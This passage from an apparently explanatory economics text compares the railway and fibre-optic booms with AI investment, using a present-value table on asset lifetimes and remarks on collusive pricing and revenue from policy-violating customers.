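The lead-time example describes the same process, but the provider's share falls much faster. Because Nordhaus counts only profits above the normal return on capital, his result means that investors in new technology rarely earn much more than they would have elsewhere, not that they usually lose money. The result is also an average over a whole economy, so a few companies could still become enormously rich.

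Investors have often earned much less than a normal return in investment booms. British railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two thirds of their value by 1850. Between 1845 and 1850, the railway network grew from about 2,400 miles to 6,100. Passengers and freight customers benefited despite the shareholders' losses. The historian Gary Hawke estimated that without railways, the transport used in England and Wales in 1865 would have cost an extra 6–11% of national income. The boom was also wasteful, because rival companies built lines between the same towns. Mark Casson has argued that a better-planned network could have given Victorian Britain the same service with about 13,000 miles of track instead of 20,000.

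Fibre-optic cables followed a similar pattern around 2000. Telecommunications companies laid far more cable than customers could use, and prices collapsed. Global Crossing, which had built an undersea network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of about $12 billion. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. Cheap capacity from the boom then helped the internet grow.

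People who expect AI investors to lose money often cite these cases to argue that society will still gain. Whether it does depends on how long the assets last. Suppose investors spend $10 billion on a network that gives users $1.5 billion a year in consumer surplus and brings in $0.4 billion a year after running costs. The table gives the present value of these amounts at a 5% annual discount rate.

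| | Network lasts 20 years | Network lasts 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Users' gain | $18.7 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Investors' income | $5.0 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Cost of building | −$10.0 billion | −$10.0 billion |
| Investors' profit or loss | −$5.0 billion | −$8.3 billion |
| Change in total surplus | +$13.7 billion | −$1.8 billion |

Railway lines and buried cables can work for decades, but an AI chip may be out of date in five years. An overbuilt AI industry would therefore leave less physical infrastructure behind, apart from its buildings and power connections, though the methods, software and scientific results people had produced with the chips would not wear out.

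Large profits wouldn't prove that AI had created much value either. Suppose the two providers with identical models agree to keep their price at $3 instead of letting competition push it down to $1. They make a $2 profit on every sale, but the models are no better than before. The profit is a transfer from customers who would otherwise have paid $1, and total surplus falls because some people stop using AI at the higher price.

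Revenue can also come from uses that harm other people. Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its usage policy accounted for 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion. Many of these violations may have been harmless, but using a model to run a fraud costs the same per token as using it to fix a bug.
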